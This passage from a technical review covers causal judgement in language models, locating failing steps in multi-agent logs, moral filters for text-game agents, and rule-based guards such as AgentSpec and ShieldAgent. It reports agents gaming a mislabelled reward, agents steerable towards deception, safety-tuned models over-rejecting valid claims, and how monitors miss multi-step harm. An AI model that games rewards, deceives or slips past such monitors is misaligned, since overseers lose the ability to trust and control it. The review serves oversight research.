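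Nie and colleagues also compared each model's confidence with the share of people who said yes. On the causal stories, the small model Alpaca-7B had the lowest average error, 0.28 against GPT-4's 0.44, although it could hardly tell a clear yes from a clear no. Its low error is possible because a model whose confidence stays near the middle is never far wrong on this measure. An evaluation therefore needs both measures, and preferably the spread of human answers for every story.

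### When a verdict about cause is partly about blame

Even when people answer a causal question unanimously, they may be judging something other than cause. In another story, a gardener called Benni uses the wrong fertiliser because a colleague told him to use the wrong can. It kills some plants when combined with the fertiliser that the colleague used. Asked whether Benni caused the plants to dry out, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working alone, answered yes, because the plants would have survived without his action. The label is no, even though the form that leads HCR-Reasoner to that answer lists Benni's action as a token cause. Claude's mistake was to answer the question literally, while people apparently took into account that Benni was not to blame.

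*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) shows the same mixture in people's ratings. In its stories, a human and an AI system hack bank accounts together, with one giving the instruction and the other carrying it out. In one version, people rated the human at 83 and the AI at 57 for causing the outcome, and their ratings for blame were almost the same, at 87 and 57. But their judgements about what would have happened otherwise did not differ between the human and the AI. The human got the higher ratings in this version whether they gave the instruction or carried it out. In another version, whichever of the two did the hacking got the higher ratings.

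Blame cannot be the whole explanation, because people also pick out causes among objects, which nobody blames. If a machine short-circuits when a black wire and a red wire both touch the battery, and only the black one is supposed to touch it, people deny that the black wire caused the short circuit. They may single out the red wire because it is the one to move to prevent another short circuit. The same habit could help someone reading an agent's log after a failure, as long as they know that it picks out what was abnormal rather than everything that mattered.

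On some questions, a model that agreed with people would be wrong. Suppose that rain and a sprinkler operate independently and either can wet a lawn. If you find the lawn wet, then learning that the sprinkler was on makes rain less likely. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) found that people make this adjustment only weakly and also tend to treat independent causes as connected. Most of the language models it tested made the adjustment strongly and kept the causes separate, so they would have scored worse on a benchmark that used people's answers as labels.

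Models also have faults of their own that a single score can hide. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) reports that safety-tuned models often rejected valid causal links, and that larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones on ambiguous questions because they declined to commit to an answer. It therefore scores models separately on accepting real causes, rejecting false ones, and abstaining when the evidence is insufficient. In a check on an agent, failures on the first two correspond to misses and false alarms.

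The wording of the question can separate some of these issues. *Small Models Think Better When They Reflect Polycontexturally* (2026) has a model explain, before it answers, how a "technically necessary" factor differs from one that an ordinary person would single out as the cause. That should help it predict people's answers. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives models separate tasks for responsibility and blame, because a person can cause something without being responsible for it, and can be responsible without being blameworthy. For an agent in a simulator, one could likewise ask separately whether the outcome depended on a particular action (which a rerun can check), whether the action broke a rule, and who should be held responsible for it.

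## Finding the step that made an agent fail

When an agent fails at a task, its developer usually has a *log* of every step the agent took and every result it got back. Finding the mistake in a long log is slow, so researchers have begun asking language models to do it. *Failure attribution* is the task of naming the step that made a run fail. It is a question of token causation about a real event rather than a story.

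Most of the research concerns *multi-agent systems*, in which several language-model agents share a task. One might plan, another browse the web and a third write code. They take turns, so only one agent acts at each step.

### What counts as the failing step

Most later work uses a definition from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Let τ be a run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if it fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replacing the action at step t with a correct one gives a new run, τ⁽ᵗ⁾. Step t is a *decisive error* if

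Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0,

which means that correcting it would have turned failure into success. If several steps pass this test, the earliest is the failing step.

The definition is unclear about what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues keep the earlier steps and adjust the later ones "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this makes the first mistake decisive in nearly every run, because a run that is correct from then on will succeed if the task is still solvable. If the agents instead carried on as usual, they might make a fatal mistake later, and then the first one would not be decisive. The decisive step in the same log can therefore differ between the two readings.

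### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 logs of failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems on questions that call for web searches and other tools. Of the logs, 126 come from teams that an algorithm assembled for each question, and these average about nine steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and average about 50 steps.

Three experts labelled the agent and the step responsible for each failure. They read the logs without rerunning anything, which took 84 hours in total, or nearly half an hour per log. Each expert was unsure about 15 to 30% of their own labels, and they discussed these until everyone agreed.

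The researchers then asked language models to find the same steps in three ways:

- *All at once:* the model reads the whole log and names the agent and the step.
- *Step by step:* the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- *By halves:* the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then does the same with that half until one step remains.

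Small errors accumulate in the last two methods. If a judge checking one step at a time wrongly objects to 5% of sound steps, it reaches a real mistake at step 30 only 23% of the time. Repeatedly halving a 50-step log until one step remains takes about six decisions, and a judge that makes each one correctly 80% of the time finds the right step 26% of the time. Reading the whole log at once avoids this, but the model must then keep track of a very long text.

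*Agent-level accuracy* is the share of logs in which the judge names the right agent, and *step-level accuracy* is the share in which it names the exact step. In 2025, the best results were 53.5% for agents and 14.2% for steps, and some methods did worse than guessing. Agent-level accuracy is less useful because a judge can score well by always naming the agent that acts most often.

### Accuracy in late 2026

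Newer models do better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent commercial models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on part of Who&When. The models named the exact step in 43 to 52% of the short logs and 25 to 39% of the long ones. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only 28 long logs, in which case the best and worst models differed by four logs.

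How a model is prompted can matter more than which model is used. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 each long log all at once, and it found the exact step that caused the failure in two of 58 logs. With a prompt that led it through what would have happened if a step had gone differently, it found the step in 17. They also tested two smaller models on LongRCA, a collection of 1,140 logs averaging 156 steps. Given each log all at once, these models were right about 1% of the time.

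### Giving the log a structure

One approach is to reorganise the log before asking which step caused the failure. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentScope, a system that turns a log into a graph. Each step becomes a node with separate fields for its purpose and instructions, its reasoning and action, and signals such as a claim that information is missing. Arrows show which steps depend on which.

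AgentScope then checks the graph against conditions that a sound run should satisfy. The researchers call these *neural invariants*, because a language model decides whether each one holds. For example, an action at step t violates one of them if

¬aligned(purposeₜ₋₁, actionₜ),

that is, if the action does not fit the purpose that the previous step set out. This would happen if an agent decided to open a spreadsheet and then ran a web search. Another invariant forbids a group of steps from repeating the group before it without making progress. AgentScope keeps every violation it finds, and a last call to the language model picks the one that best explains the failure.

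On a test set called AgentErrata, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 found the exact step that made the agent fail in only 2 to 4% of logs when they read each whole log at once, and in 28 to 31% with AgentScope. But this test suits AgentScope, because Bi and colleagues built it by planting errors in 303 successful runs, using the same ten kinds of error that AgentScope looks for. On Who&When, GPT-5.1 did no better with AgentScope than when it read the logs step by step. When it wasn't given the correct answer to the original question, both methods scored 25.4% on the short logs, and on the long ones AgentScope scored 22.4% and reading step by step scored 24.1%.

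*Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had more success on Who&When with a system that follows information through the run. DeFA first builds a *dependency graph*. Some of its arrows come from the format of the log, such as the link between a request to a tool and the tool's reply. A language model adds others wherever a later step uses something from an earlier one. DeFA gives the model long logs one segment at a time, with the segment in full and short summaries of the rest. It then marks suspicious steps and traces where each step's information came from and how later steps used it. The model chooses the decisive error from the resulting graph.

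In one example, the agents had to count the films that two top-ten rankings had in common. At step 12, a browsing agent retrieved a table of rankings. At step 16, another agent compared the two lists, and step 19 gave the answer as five instead of the correct six. DeFA links the steps as 12 → 16 → 19, so it is natural to compare each step's input with its output. The table from step 12 correctly had *Demon Slayer* in tenth place and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it. Step 16 put *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten and left out *Demon Slayer*. Step 19 only repeated the result, so the mistake was at step 16, the step the experts also labeled as the mistake.

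The arrows themselves seem to help. Removing the arrows between suspicious steps and their attached explanations, while keeping the same steps and evidence, lowered step-level accuracy from 52.7% to 40.2%.

CoLFA builds its links with less computation. It starts from the final answer and works backwards by fixed rules, following assignments from one agent to another and distinctive numbers or phrases that recur. It then needs only one call to a language model. The table shows exact-step accuracy for the three systems and for the same models when given each whole log at once.

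| Logs | Model | All at once | With structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentErrata | GPT-5.1 | 3.3% | 31.4% (AgentScope) |
| Who&When | GLM-5.2 | 17.9% | 52.7% (DeFA) |
| Who&When | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28.3% | 46.2% (CoLFA) |
| Who&When Pro | GLM-5.2 | 69.7% | 80.3% (DeFA) |
| LongRCA | GLM-5.3-Flash | 1.1% | 23.6% (CoLFA) |

Because reading the whole log at once is a weak baseline, the gains in the table look larger than they are. The best rival method reached 43.5% on Who&When with GLM-5.2, and CoLFA beat its strongest rival on LongRCA by about two points. Long logs also remain a problem. DeFA was right only 17.2% of the time on Who&When logs with more than 32 steps.

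Many of the plain judge's errors are only a few steps off. Given the whole log at once, GLM-5.2 named the exact step in 17.9% of the Who&When logs but came within one step in 46.7%. DeFA's score rose only from 52.7% for the exact step to 57.1% within one step. Within three steps, the two were almost level, at 68.5% for the plain judge and 71.7% for DeFA. The plain judge may often find the right passage but miscount the steps. That would matter little to a developer who reads the surrounding text anyway, although three steps either way covers most of a nine-step log. A program that automatically corrects the named step would need the exact one.

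### Signals inside the model

Zheng and colleagues asked whether judges fail because they lack the information or because it does not reach their answers. They ran logs through seven small open models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and recorded the internal vector at the end of each step. They then trained a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the vector's numbers, to separate failing steps from the rest. In a new log, they pick the step with the highest score as the failing one.

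For the largest of these models, Qwen 7B, the probe found the exact step in 47.6% of the short logs, and the best of three prompts found it in 14.3%. On the long logs, the figures were 28.6% and 7.1%. The researchers call this difference a "knows-but-won't-say gap".

The researchers suggest that the parts of the network that locate the mistake are only weakly connected to the parts that write the answer. To test this, they identified two groups of *attention heads*, components that control how much the model draws on each earlier token. The first group drew most heavily on the failing step in the training logs, and the second contributed most to whatever answer the model gave. The researchers took a vote among the first group and pushed the second group towards the step that won. This method, called *grafting*, beat the best prompt in all 14 combinations of model and log type. For Qwen 7B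 on short logs, it raised accuracy to 30.2%.

Grafting is fairly good evidence that the models contain a usable signal, but weaker evidence that they represent which step failed. The researchers used labelled failing steps to train the probe and choose the heads, whereas the prompted model was given no labelled examples. A probe could score well by learning features that correlate with the label, such as an early position or a certain type of agent. This explanation is more plausible because even the 0.5-billion-parameter model gave a probe accuracy of 36.5% on the short logs. Training a probe on only the position and the agent's role would show how much of the accuracy these clues can produce.

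*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) depends less on labels. Its method, SOAP, measures how unusual each step's vector is compared with those in other failed runs, and needs labelled steps only to choose its settings. The consequences of a mistake often look worse than the mistake. In one log, a wrong click at step 12 opens an irrelevant page, and the agent spends the following steps trying to recover. A judge that scores steps separately may pick one of those attempts instead of the click. SOAP therefore raises a step's score if the later steps that draw on it look bad. With a 9-billion-parameter model, it found the exact step in 47.6% of the short Who&When logs and 34.5% of the long ones.

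### When several answers are defensible

A judge can also lose points for a reasonable answer. Bi and colleagues describe a Who&When log in which a browsing agent was supposed to gather details about some television series. At step 4, it returned a page of search results without extracting anything, and the experts labelled this as the failing step. But opening a results page is a normal way to begin. By steps 11 and 15, the agent was repeatedly clicking on the same page, even after new instructions. The run stopped because a content filter blocked a request. Someone improving the agent might reasonably start with the repeated clicking, and nobody knows whether a better step 4 would have prevented it.

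*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that such cases are common and that a benchmark should not force a single answer. For its benchmark, MP-Bench, three experts independently read 289 logs and marked every step they thought contributed to the failure, explaining why and what the agent should have done instead. Of the marked steps, only 16.2% were marked by all three experts, 27.8% by two, and 56.1% by one. Some of the disagreement was about strategy. For instance, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code.

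MP-Bench ranks the steps in each log by how many experts marked them. A language model reads the log three times, and its answers produce a second ranking. The score compares the top five steps in the two rankings, giving the most weight to the highest places, and is 1 if they match in order. On long logs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44, compared with 0.13 for random rankings. On short logs, Claude scored 0.79 and random rankings scored 0.31. Replacing the three Claude readings with one each from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two OpenAI models raised the score on long logs to 0.50.

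In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made language models look worse at this task than they are. That is partly right, but their scoring gives credit for partial matches, so a score of 0.44 can't be compared with an accuracy of 44%. Their experts also answered a broader question, and people who agree about which step was decisive may still differ on how many lesser mistakes to mark.

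*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found more agreement when annotators had to choose one step. Before any discussion, their agreement was 0.64 for steps and 0.72 for agents, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It also defines the failing step differently, as the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through. The failing step is then the check, whereas under the definition in Who&When it would normally be the invention. A judge could therefore give the same correct account of a run and be marked right on one benchmark and wrong on the other.

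### Rerunning the task

All these judges work from a record of what happened, while the definition of a failing step is about what would have happened otherwise. 

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues, as its title indicates, that someone has to run the alternative.

Chen and colleagues made this possible with TraceElephant, a set of 220 failed runs that come with the working systems that produced them. Their rerunning method has a language model propose likely steps from the log, then restarts the system from each step to check it. This raised average step-level accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, or from 67 correct logs to 73. Seeing each agent's inputs helped much more, as accuracy was 16 to 17% with only the agents' outputs, as in Who&When.

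Rerunning may still be a good test despite the small gain. Reruns can only confirm or reject steps that the model has already proposed. The score also measures agreement with labels that people chose by reading. If a rerun shows that correcting step 9 rescues the task but the label is step 4, the method's answer is scored as wrong even though it has better evidence.

Rerunning has problems of its own. Language-model agents behave partly at random, so a failed task may succeed the second time with no correction at all. The quantity to measure is

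P(success after correcting step t) − P(success after keeping step t),

with many reruns from that step for each term. If the correction really raises the success rate from 40% to 70%, it takes roughly 40 reruns of each kind to detect this reliably. The correction must also be one that the agent could have made at the time. If someone replaces a search query with the final answer, the run will succeed whichever step they replace.

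Other methods use extra runs differently. According to Deng and colleagues, REFLECT and CausalFlow change individual steps to test directly which ones caused the failure. FAMAS repeats the task and scores steps by how they vary across the runs. The scores can suggest where to look, but a step may be correlated with failure without causing it. AgenTracer uses replays and planted errors to produce training data.

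The test can also be run in reverse, by planting an error in a run that succeeded. If the run then fails, the changed step made the difference. Who&When Pro uses planted errors, so its labels depend less on opinion. But planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. GLM-5.2, reading each run all at once, found 69.7% of them, compared with 17.9% of the failing steps in Who&When. Differences in length may explain some of this gap, and doubtful labels in Who&When may explain more of it.

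A simulated alternative is weaker evidence than a real one. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) fits a causal model to logs and uses it to estimate how much the result would have improved if a step had gone well. The paper reports step-level accuracy of up to 36.2%. But if the fitted model has a false link, as COMET's models of Pong and Freeway did, the simulation will repeat the error.

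A developer may care most about whether a diagnosis leads to a better agent. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested this for CoLFA by correcting the steps it identifies and rerunning the tasks. Deng and colleagues tested it indirectly by giving DeFA's diagnoses to a program that writes advice for an agent based on its past runs, then testing the agent on 100 new spreadsheet tasks. The agent's success rate was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than when the program used its own diagnoses. A diagnosis can lead to useful advice even if it identifies the wrong step, for example by correctly describing a mistake the agent often makes.

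## A moral-judgement model that filters actions in text games

A filter judges each action before an agent takes it and makes harmful ones less likely, whereas failure attribution starts after the agent has failed. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) built a filter from a language model trained on everyday moral judgements. They tested it on agents that play text adventure games, in which the player reads a description of a scene and types commands such as "open door".

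These games give points for solving puzzles, and they often ignore harm or even reward it. In walkthroughs that experts wrote to reach the full score quickly, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral by the researchers' labels.

### Labelling harm in the source code

The researchers used 25 games by Infocom, a leading game company of the 1980s. A team of students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and marking every place where something morally significant could happen. Each of the 3,712 labels records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Killing a person counts as 3, theft as 2 and trespassing as 1. Two annotators who labelled the same 42 scenes agreed on how serious an event was 95% of the time.

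A label means only that an action has a bad side, which something else may outweigh. In the spy game Border Zone, toppling a street vendor's cart counts as a harm of degree 2, although it delays a man chasing the player.

An agent's *immorality score* for one run is the sum of the degrees of its harms to others, so three trespasses count as much as one killing.

### Subtracting a penalty

The agent, called CALM, has two parts. The language model GPT-2 proposes commands that suit the scene, and a second network estimates the value Q(c, a) of each command a in context c. The judge is a third network, the language model RoBERTa, which the researchers had trained on short everyday situations with moral labels. For the command "topple cart", it receives the sentence "I topple cart." and returns a score f(a) for how immoral that is. The agent then replaces Q with

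Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − γ · 1[f(a) > τ],

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The researchers set the threshold τ to 0.39 and the penalty γ to 10.

The agent picks each command with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Suppose it is choosing among three commands, with these invented values and scores:

| Command | Q | Judge's score | Q′ | Probability before | Probability after |
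|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| topple cart | 2.0 | 0.60 | −8.0 | 55% | 0.005% |
| run west | 1.5 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 33% | 73% |
| wait | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 12% | 27% |

The penalty nearly rules out a flagged command, but if the judge flagged all three, each would lose 10 and their probabilities would not change.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried subtracting γ · f(a) without a threshold. A harmless command with a score of 0.1 then loses a full point, so small errors in the scores affect every choice. Agents with this version made less progress and did more harm than agents with the threshold.

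### Three agents compared

The researchers trained agents on every game from five starting points, the last of which was 80% of the way through the walkthrough. The perfect filter uses the games' own labels instead of the judge. "Progress" is the share of the remaining points that the agent earned.

| Agent | Progress | Immorality score | Immorality per 1% of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 3.68% | 3.13 | 0.85 |
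| Learned filter | 3.64% | 1.90 | 0.52 |
| Perfect filter | 3.52% | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Expert walkthrough | 100% | 14.12 | 0.14 |

The learned filter reduced the immorality score by 39%, about two-fifths of the reduction the perfect filter achieved. The paper's text gives the reduction as 64%, apparently because the unfiltered agent's score is about 65% higher than the filtered agent's. The score fell in 22 of the 25 games, but just over half of the total reduction came from two of them, Starcross and Moonmist.

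The filter hardly changed the agents' progress, but this is weak evidence that it doesn't hinder them, because none of the agents got far. The experts' walkthroughs include a good deal of harm, some of it probably unavoidable, and an agent barred from nearly all harmful actions might get stuck where the game requires one.

*Patronus*, a later rerun by Sagar on five of the games, was less favourable to the filter. Agents with the learned filter made less progress than those without it (5.00% against 6.55%) and did slightly more harm per percent of progress. Sagar used different labels and shorter training, so these results are not directly comparable with those from 2021. In the 2021 results for the same five games, the filter reduced the immorality score by only 16%.

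### What the judge got wrong

The perfect filter's remaining score of 0.13 comes from situations where CALM had no harmless option. The other 1.77 or so of the learned filter's score comes from the judge's errors.

The judge makes some errors because it receives the command without the scene. In the circus game Ballyhoo, a guard takes off his sunglasses to show that he has lost his eyes. If the player types "get glasses", the game refuses because that would be "blind theft", and the label records an attempted theft. The next command, "go west", takes the player into a restricted area. Even an excellent judge could not detect theft or trespassing from the sentences "I get glasses." and "I go west." alone.

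The judge also often made mistakes with the information it did have. On a hard set of everyday moral questions, it was right 63.4% of the time. The researchers then had it score 100 proposed commands at each step of the walkthroughs. Given one harmful and one harmless command, it scored the harmful one higher 72.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

They chose the threshold of 0.39 because it produced a false-alarm rate of 10% on this test. They therefore used the games' labels to set the threshold, though not to train the judge. False alarms may have done little damage because the agent usually had other harmless commands to choose from.

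RoBERTa dates from 2019. A current language model that could read the whole scene would avoid many of these mistakes, so the 2021 scores are a poor guide to how well such a filter could work now.

### Steering an agent that has already learned to play

In 2023, Alexander Pan and colleagues published MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text games in which the player picks actions from a list. Its labels, which GPT-4 helped to produce, cover 13 kinds of ethical violation, as well as gains in power and harm to other characters' well-being. The researchers reused the penalty from Jiminy Cricket, with separate scores for violations, power and harm to well-being, and called it an artificial conscience. Like the original, it applies during training, so changing the values requires retraining the agent.

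Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, avoid retraining. They take an agent that has learned to maximise points and mix its action probabilities with those of a judge:

π(a) = (1 − α) P_game(a) + α P_judge(a).

P_judge is high for actions the judge rates as unlikely to involve deception, for example. If the game policy gives a lie a probability of 0.8 and the judge gives it 0.1, then with α = 0.5 the agent lies with probability 0.45, which is far from a near-ban.

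The table shows results on ten games, with violations scaled so that random play scores 100. Mujtaba and colleagues steered against one kind of violation at a time. For the steered agents and the perfect judge, the deception column therefore shows agents steered against deception, the killing column shows agents steered against killing, and "all violations" is an average over agents with different targets.

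| Agent | Points | All violations | Deception | Killing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| No steering | 29.7 | 162 | 142 | 162 |
| Conscience during training | 27.7 | 106 | 98 | 102 |
| Steered, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 79 | 101 |
| Steered, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 65 | 50 |
| Perfect judge | 13.1 | 82 | 34 | 30 |

Steering reduces deception more than the conscience from training does, and Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that it is the better method. But the steered agent with α = 0.5 lost nearly half its points, and its total violations were no lower than those of random play. The agent with the conscience kept 93% of its points and committed about a third fewer violations than the unsteered agent. The best evidence for steering is therefore its effect on the violation it targets.

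Steering against one violation can also encourage another. Killing and deception tended to move in opposite directions, probably because lying is often the alternative to violence in the games. The researchers could also reverse the method: when they steered the agent with the conscience towards deception, its deception score rose from 98 to 162. Being able to reverse the steering would help someone who wanted to undo a mistaken norm, but it means that the protection depends on who controls the settings.

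Choosing α by hand is also awkward. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) subtracts a penalty built from several judges' scores and adjusts the penalty's strength as the agent acts to keep violations near a chosen rate.

### Whether the judge works in new games

A learned judge may not need labels for each new game. Mujtaba and colleagues trained their judges on one set of MACHIAVELLI games and tested them on others with quite different content. On average, the judges detected 89.6% of the labelled violations.

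This is good evidence of transfer, but the judges raised many false alarms. The judge for killing missed only 6% of cases, yet its published scores imply that only about one in nine of its alarms was correct, because killings are rare. Mujtaba and colleagues accept the false alarms because they only make the agent more cautious. That is reasonable in a game, but would be less so for an agent with work to finish. The false alarms may also explain some of the points lost in the games.

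The test on new games was also limited to games labelled under the same scheme. In *Human-Guided Moral Decision Making in Text-Based Games*, Shi, Fang and colleagues consider relying on language models' moral awareness in different contexts problematic, because human morality is complex and often unstated. Their agent instead learns a person's values from a small amount of feedback.

### A score without a reason

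A log of the filter's decisions can show that the agent proposed toppling the cart and that the judge scored this at 0.60, but not whether the score reflects damage to property, danger to bystanders or simply the word "topple". Separate judges for deception, killing and theft narrow this down, but a reader still cannot tell which fact in the scene affected the score.

In *NLP and reinforcement learning to generate morally aligned text*, De Leeuw (2023) judged scenes using a list of about 1,000 words with moral ratings, so anyone can see exactly why a scene was flagged. But the list missed most of the harm in the murder mystery Suspect. It flagged about 25% of the labelled scenes as immoral, while De Leeuw's team had marked 92% of them.

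Sagar splits the penalty into five weighted parts (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) and gives good actions a bonus. A language model assigned the labels for these parts, and 19% of the 150 labels Sagar checked were entirely wrong. In the game Enchanter, for example, the player gets a warning when trying to enter a dangerous area, and the language model labelled this as care. With equal weights, walking towards the danger gained 2 points of value, and one agent exploited this heavily. "Care" would appear in its log as the reason for trying to walk into danger.

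A language-model agent could also write out its moral reasoning. *MoralReason* (2025) trains both this reasoning and the final decision, because agents trained only on decisions are harder to interpret. However, the experiments with hidden hints showed that a written reason may leave out what determined the choice.

### Harm spread over several steps

Li, Devidze and colleagues (2024), in *Ethics in Action*, call the penalty myopic because it depends only on the immediate action. Suppose a lie would let the player leave a castle at once, while the honest route leads to a locked vault that the player can escape only by committing two thefts. The filter blocks the lie, so the agent ends up stealing twice.

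Li and colleagues train a network M to estimate the harm still to come, much as Q estimates future reward. After each action, training moves M towards

(harm now) + 0.9 × M(next state, next action),

if later harm counts for 10% less with each step. With every harmful action counting as 1, the lie costs 1 and the honest route costs 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, so the agent would prefer the lie. But M learns from the games' own labels, so this method gives up the main advantage of a judge trained elsewhere.

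Adding up harm scores does not help if no single step looks harmful. Suppose an office agent copies a customer list into a shared folder and, a week later, gives a supplier access to that folder. A judge might score each action at 0.1, although together they leak the list. To detect the leak, the judge would need information about what was already in the folder.

Error rates for single actions can also make an agent look safer than it is. If each action has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, 63% of 100-action runs will contain at least one harmful action. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, therefore recommends reporting both where violations occur and how many runs contain one.

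*HINTBench* (2026) tests whether an auditor can identify unsafe runs and their risky steps when nobody is attacking the agent. The auditor sees the full history only after the run is over. *StepSafe* (2026) points out that a monitor meant to prevent harm must also learn when to intervene. Existing labels mark unsafe steps, but not when the risk first became visible or the last moment at which stopping the agent would still have helped. For the customer list, that last moment is just before the supplier gets access.

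Another approach is to predict an action's consequences before it runs. *SafePred* (2026) does this with a language model and reports recognising long-term risks better than guards without predictions. However, open models without extra training often mistook reasonable exploration for high risk. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that such predictions are unreliable for serious risks, especially many steps ahead, where they would most help a model that judges single actions.

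## Checking an agent's actions against written rules before they run

The moral filter in the text games could show that it had penalised toppling a cart, but not why. With a guard that applies written rules, the reasons for its decisions are written down before the agent acts. A company can read the rule "ask before paying a stranger", change it, and later look up which rule stopped a payment. But the guard still has to determine whether the recipient is a stranger, which is often harder than applying the rule.

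*GuardianAgentBench* (2026), which has 580 test scenarios, found that intervening when an action is about to run works substantially better than defences that rely on the prompt, such as putting the rules in the agent's instructions and trusting the agent to follow them.

### A payment in AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a *trigger* (the event that activates it), a *check* (conditions that must all be true) and an *enforcement* (what happens then). One of their rules, in plain words, is:

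- Trigger: the agent is about to transfer money.
- Check: the recipient is not a verified family member.
- Enforcement: ask the user.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son. A language model plans the transfer. Before the transfer runs, AgentSpec pauses the agent, matches the action to the rule's trigger and calls the function is_to_family_member. The function returns "true", so the rule's condition, that the recipient is not family, is false and the payment goes through. If the recipient were a new colleague, the user would have to confirm the payment. Everything after the planning is ordinary code. In tests, evaluating the conditions took one to three milliseconds on average, while the agents took 10 to 25 seconds per task.

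The rule's reliability depends on that function, which the developer has to supply. Wang and colleagues point out that the user may know several people called Bob. If the function compares only first names, a colleague called Bob counts as family and gets the money without the user being asked. A reader can see from the rule that it ignores the amount, but has to read the function's code to find the problem with names.

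AgentSpec can also stop the agent, run a prepared action, or tell the agent's language model that it has broken a rule and let it choose again. With the last option, code detects the violation, but the model decides how to respond.

### Tests of hand-written rules

Wang and colleagues first wrote the rules themselves. They gave a programming agent 750 risky instructions, 30 for each of 25 kinds of risk. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs. In two categories, the agent's 58 programs did not contain the requested flaw. Excluding those, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%.

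When the researchers inspected the flagged programs, they judged 58 to be harmless, so about one alarm in six was false. This test can't give the false-alarm rate on ordinary programs, because every instruction in it was meant to be risky. Results also varied by category. The rule for one security flaw, which leaks information through side effects such as timing, flagged only three of 25 programs. The rule against deleting sensitive files went untested because the agent refused all 30 of those instructions.

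A second test used a simulated household robot and did include safe tasks. Without rules, the robot carried out up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category, and with rules it carried out none. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%, so the rules seem to have prevented it from completing about one in 14 of the safe tasks it could otherwise do.

One rule prevented 96 of the 250 hazards by stopping the robot from pouring liquid onto anything not on a list of objects that may get wet, such as houseplants. Listing permitted objects is cautious because it blocks pouring onto any object the list's author forgot, whereas a list of forbidden objects would allow it.

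### When a language model writes the rules

Wang and colleagues then had OpenAI's model o1 write the rules from descriptions of the risks and some examples. The rules caught 87.3% of the risky programs in the part of the data o1 had not seen. Some misses came from rules that were too narrow. Given examples of important configuration files, o1 wrote rules that protected those files but not similar ones.

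The paper describes its 95.56% figure for the robot in two ways. Its results table gives it as the share of hazards that the rules stopped, which would mean they missed about 4%. Elsewhere, the paper calls it the *precision*, the share of alarms that were correct, and reports a *recall*, the share of hazards caught, of 70.96%, which would mean the rules missed 29%. The paper's explanation of the recall figure refers to missed hazards, which favours the second reading.

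The individual errors are easier to interpret. One rule was supposed to stop the robot from misplacing a lighted candle, but didn't check whether the candle was lit. Another wrongly allowed the robot to put a kettle full of wine on the stove. For the guideline "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results", o1 wrote a rule that banned all pouring, so the robot could not water a plant.

In a driving simulator, rules that people had written in earlier work kept the car within the law in all eight scenarios, while o1's rules did so in five. One of o1's rules applied a speed limit for fog and rain only to the fast lane. As with the rules that GPT-4o wrote for game agents, a person could find many of these mistakes by reading the code. But the person has to know what is missing, since a rule about candles can look complete even if it has no condition for whether they are lit.

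### Deleting a file in ShieldAgent

Companies often have written policies, but these are in long documents that code cannot apply. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses GPT-4o to turn such documents into logical rules. The model extracts each policy, translates it into logic, splits vague rules into more specific ones and merges duplicates. People can then review the resulting rules.

From the handbook of the software company GitLab, it produced this rule, where ∧ means "and" and → means "implies":

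(confidential(data) ∧ ¬authorised(user)) → ¬delete(data).

When an agent is about to delete a customer list, for example, ShieldAgent identifies the action as a deletion and retrieves only the rules relevant to deletions. It must then establish whether the list is confidential and whether the user has authorisation. A language model plans these checks, which can include searching the record of the agent's work, putting yes-or-no questions to a smaller model, or sending content to a moderation service. Once every condition is marked true or false, code checks the action against the rules.

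A violation does not automatically block the action. Each rule r has a learned weight θᵣ, and a situation w has the probability

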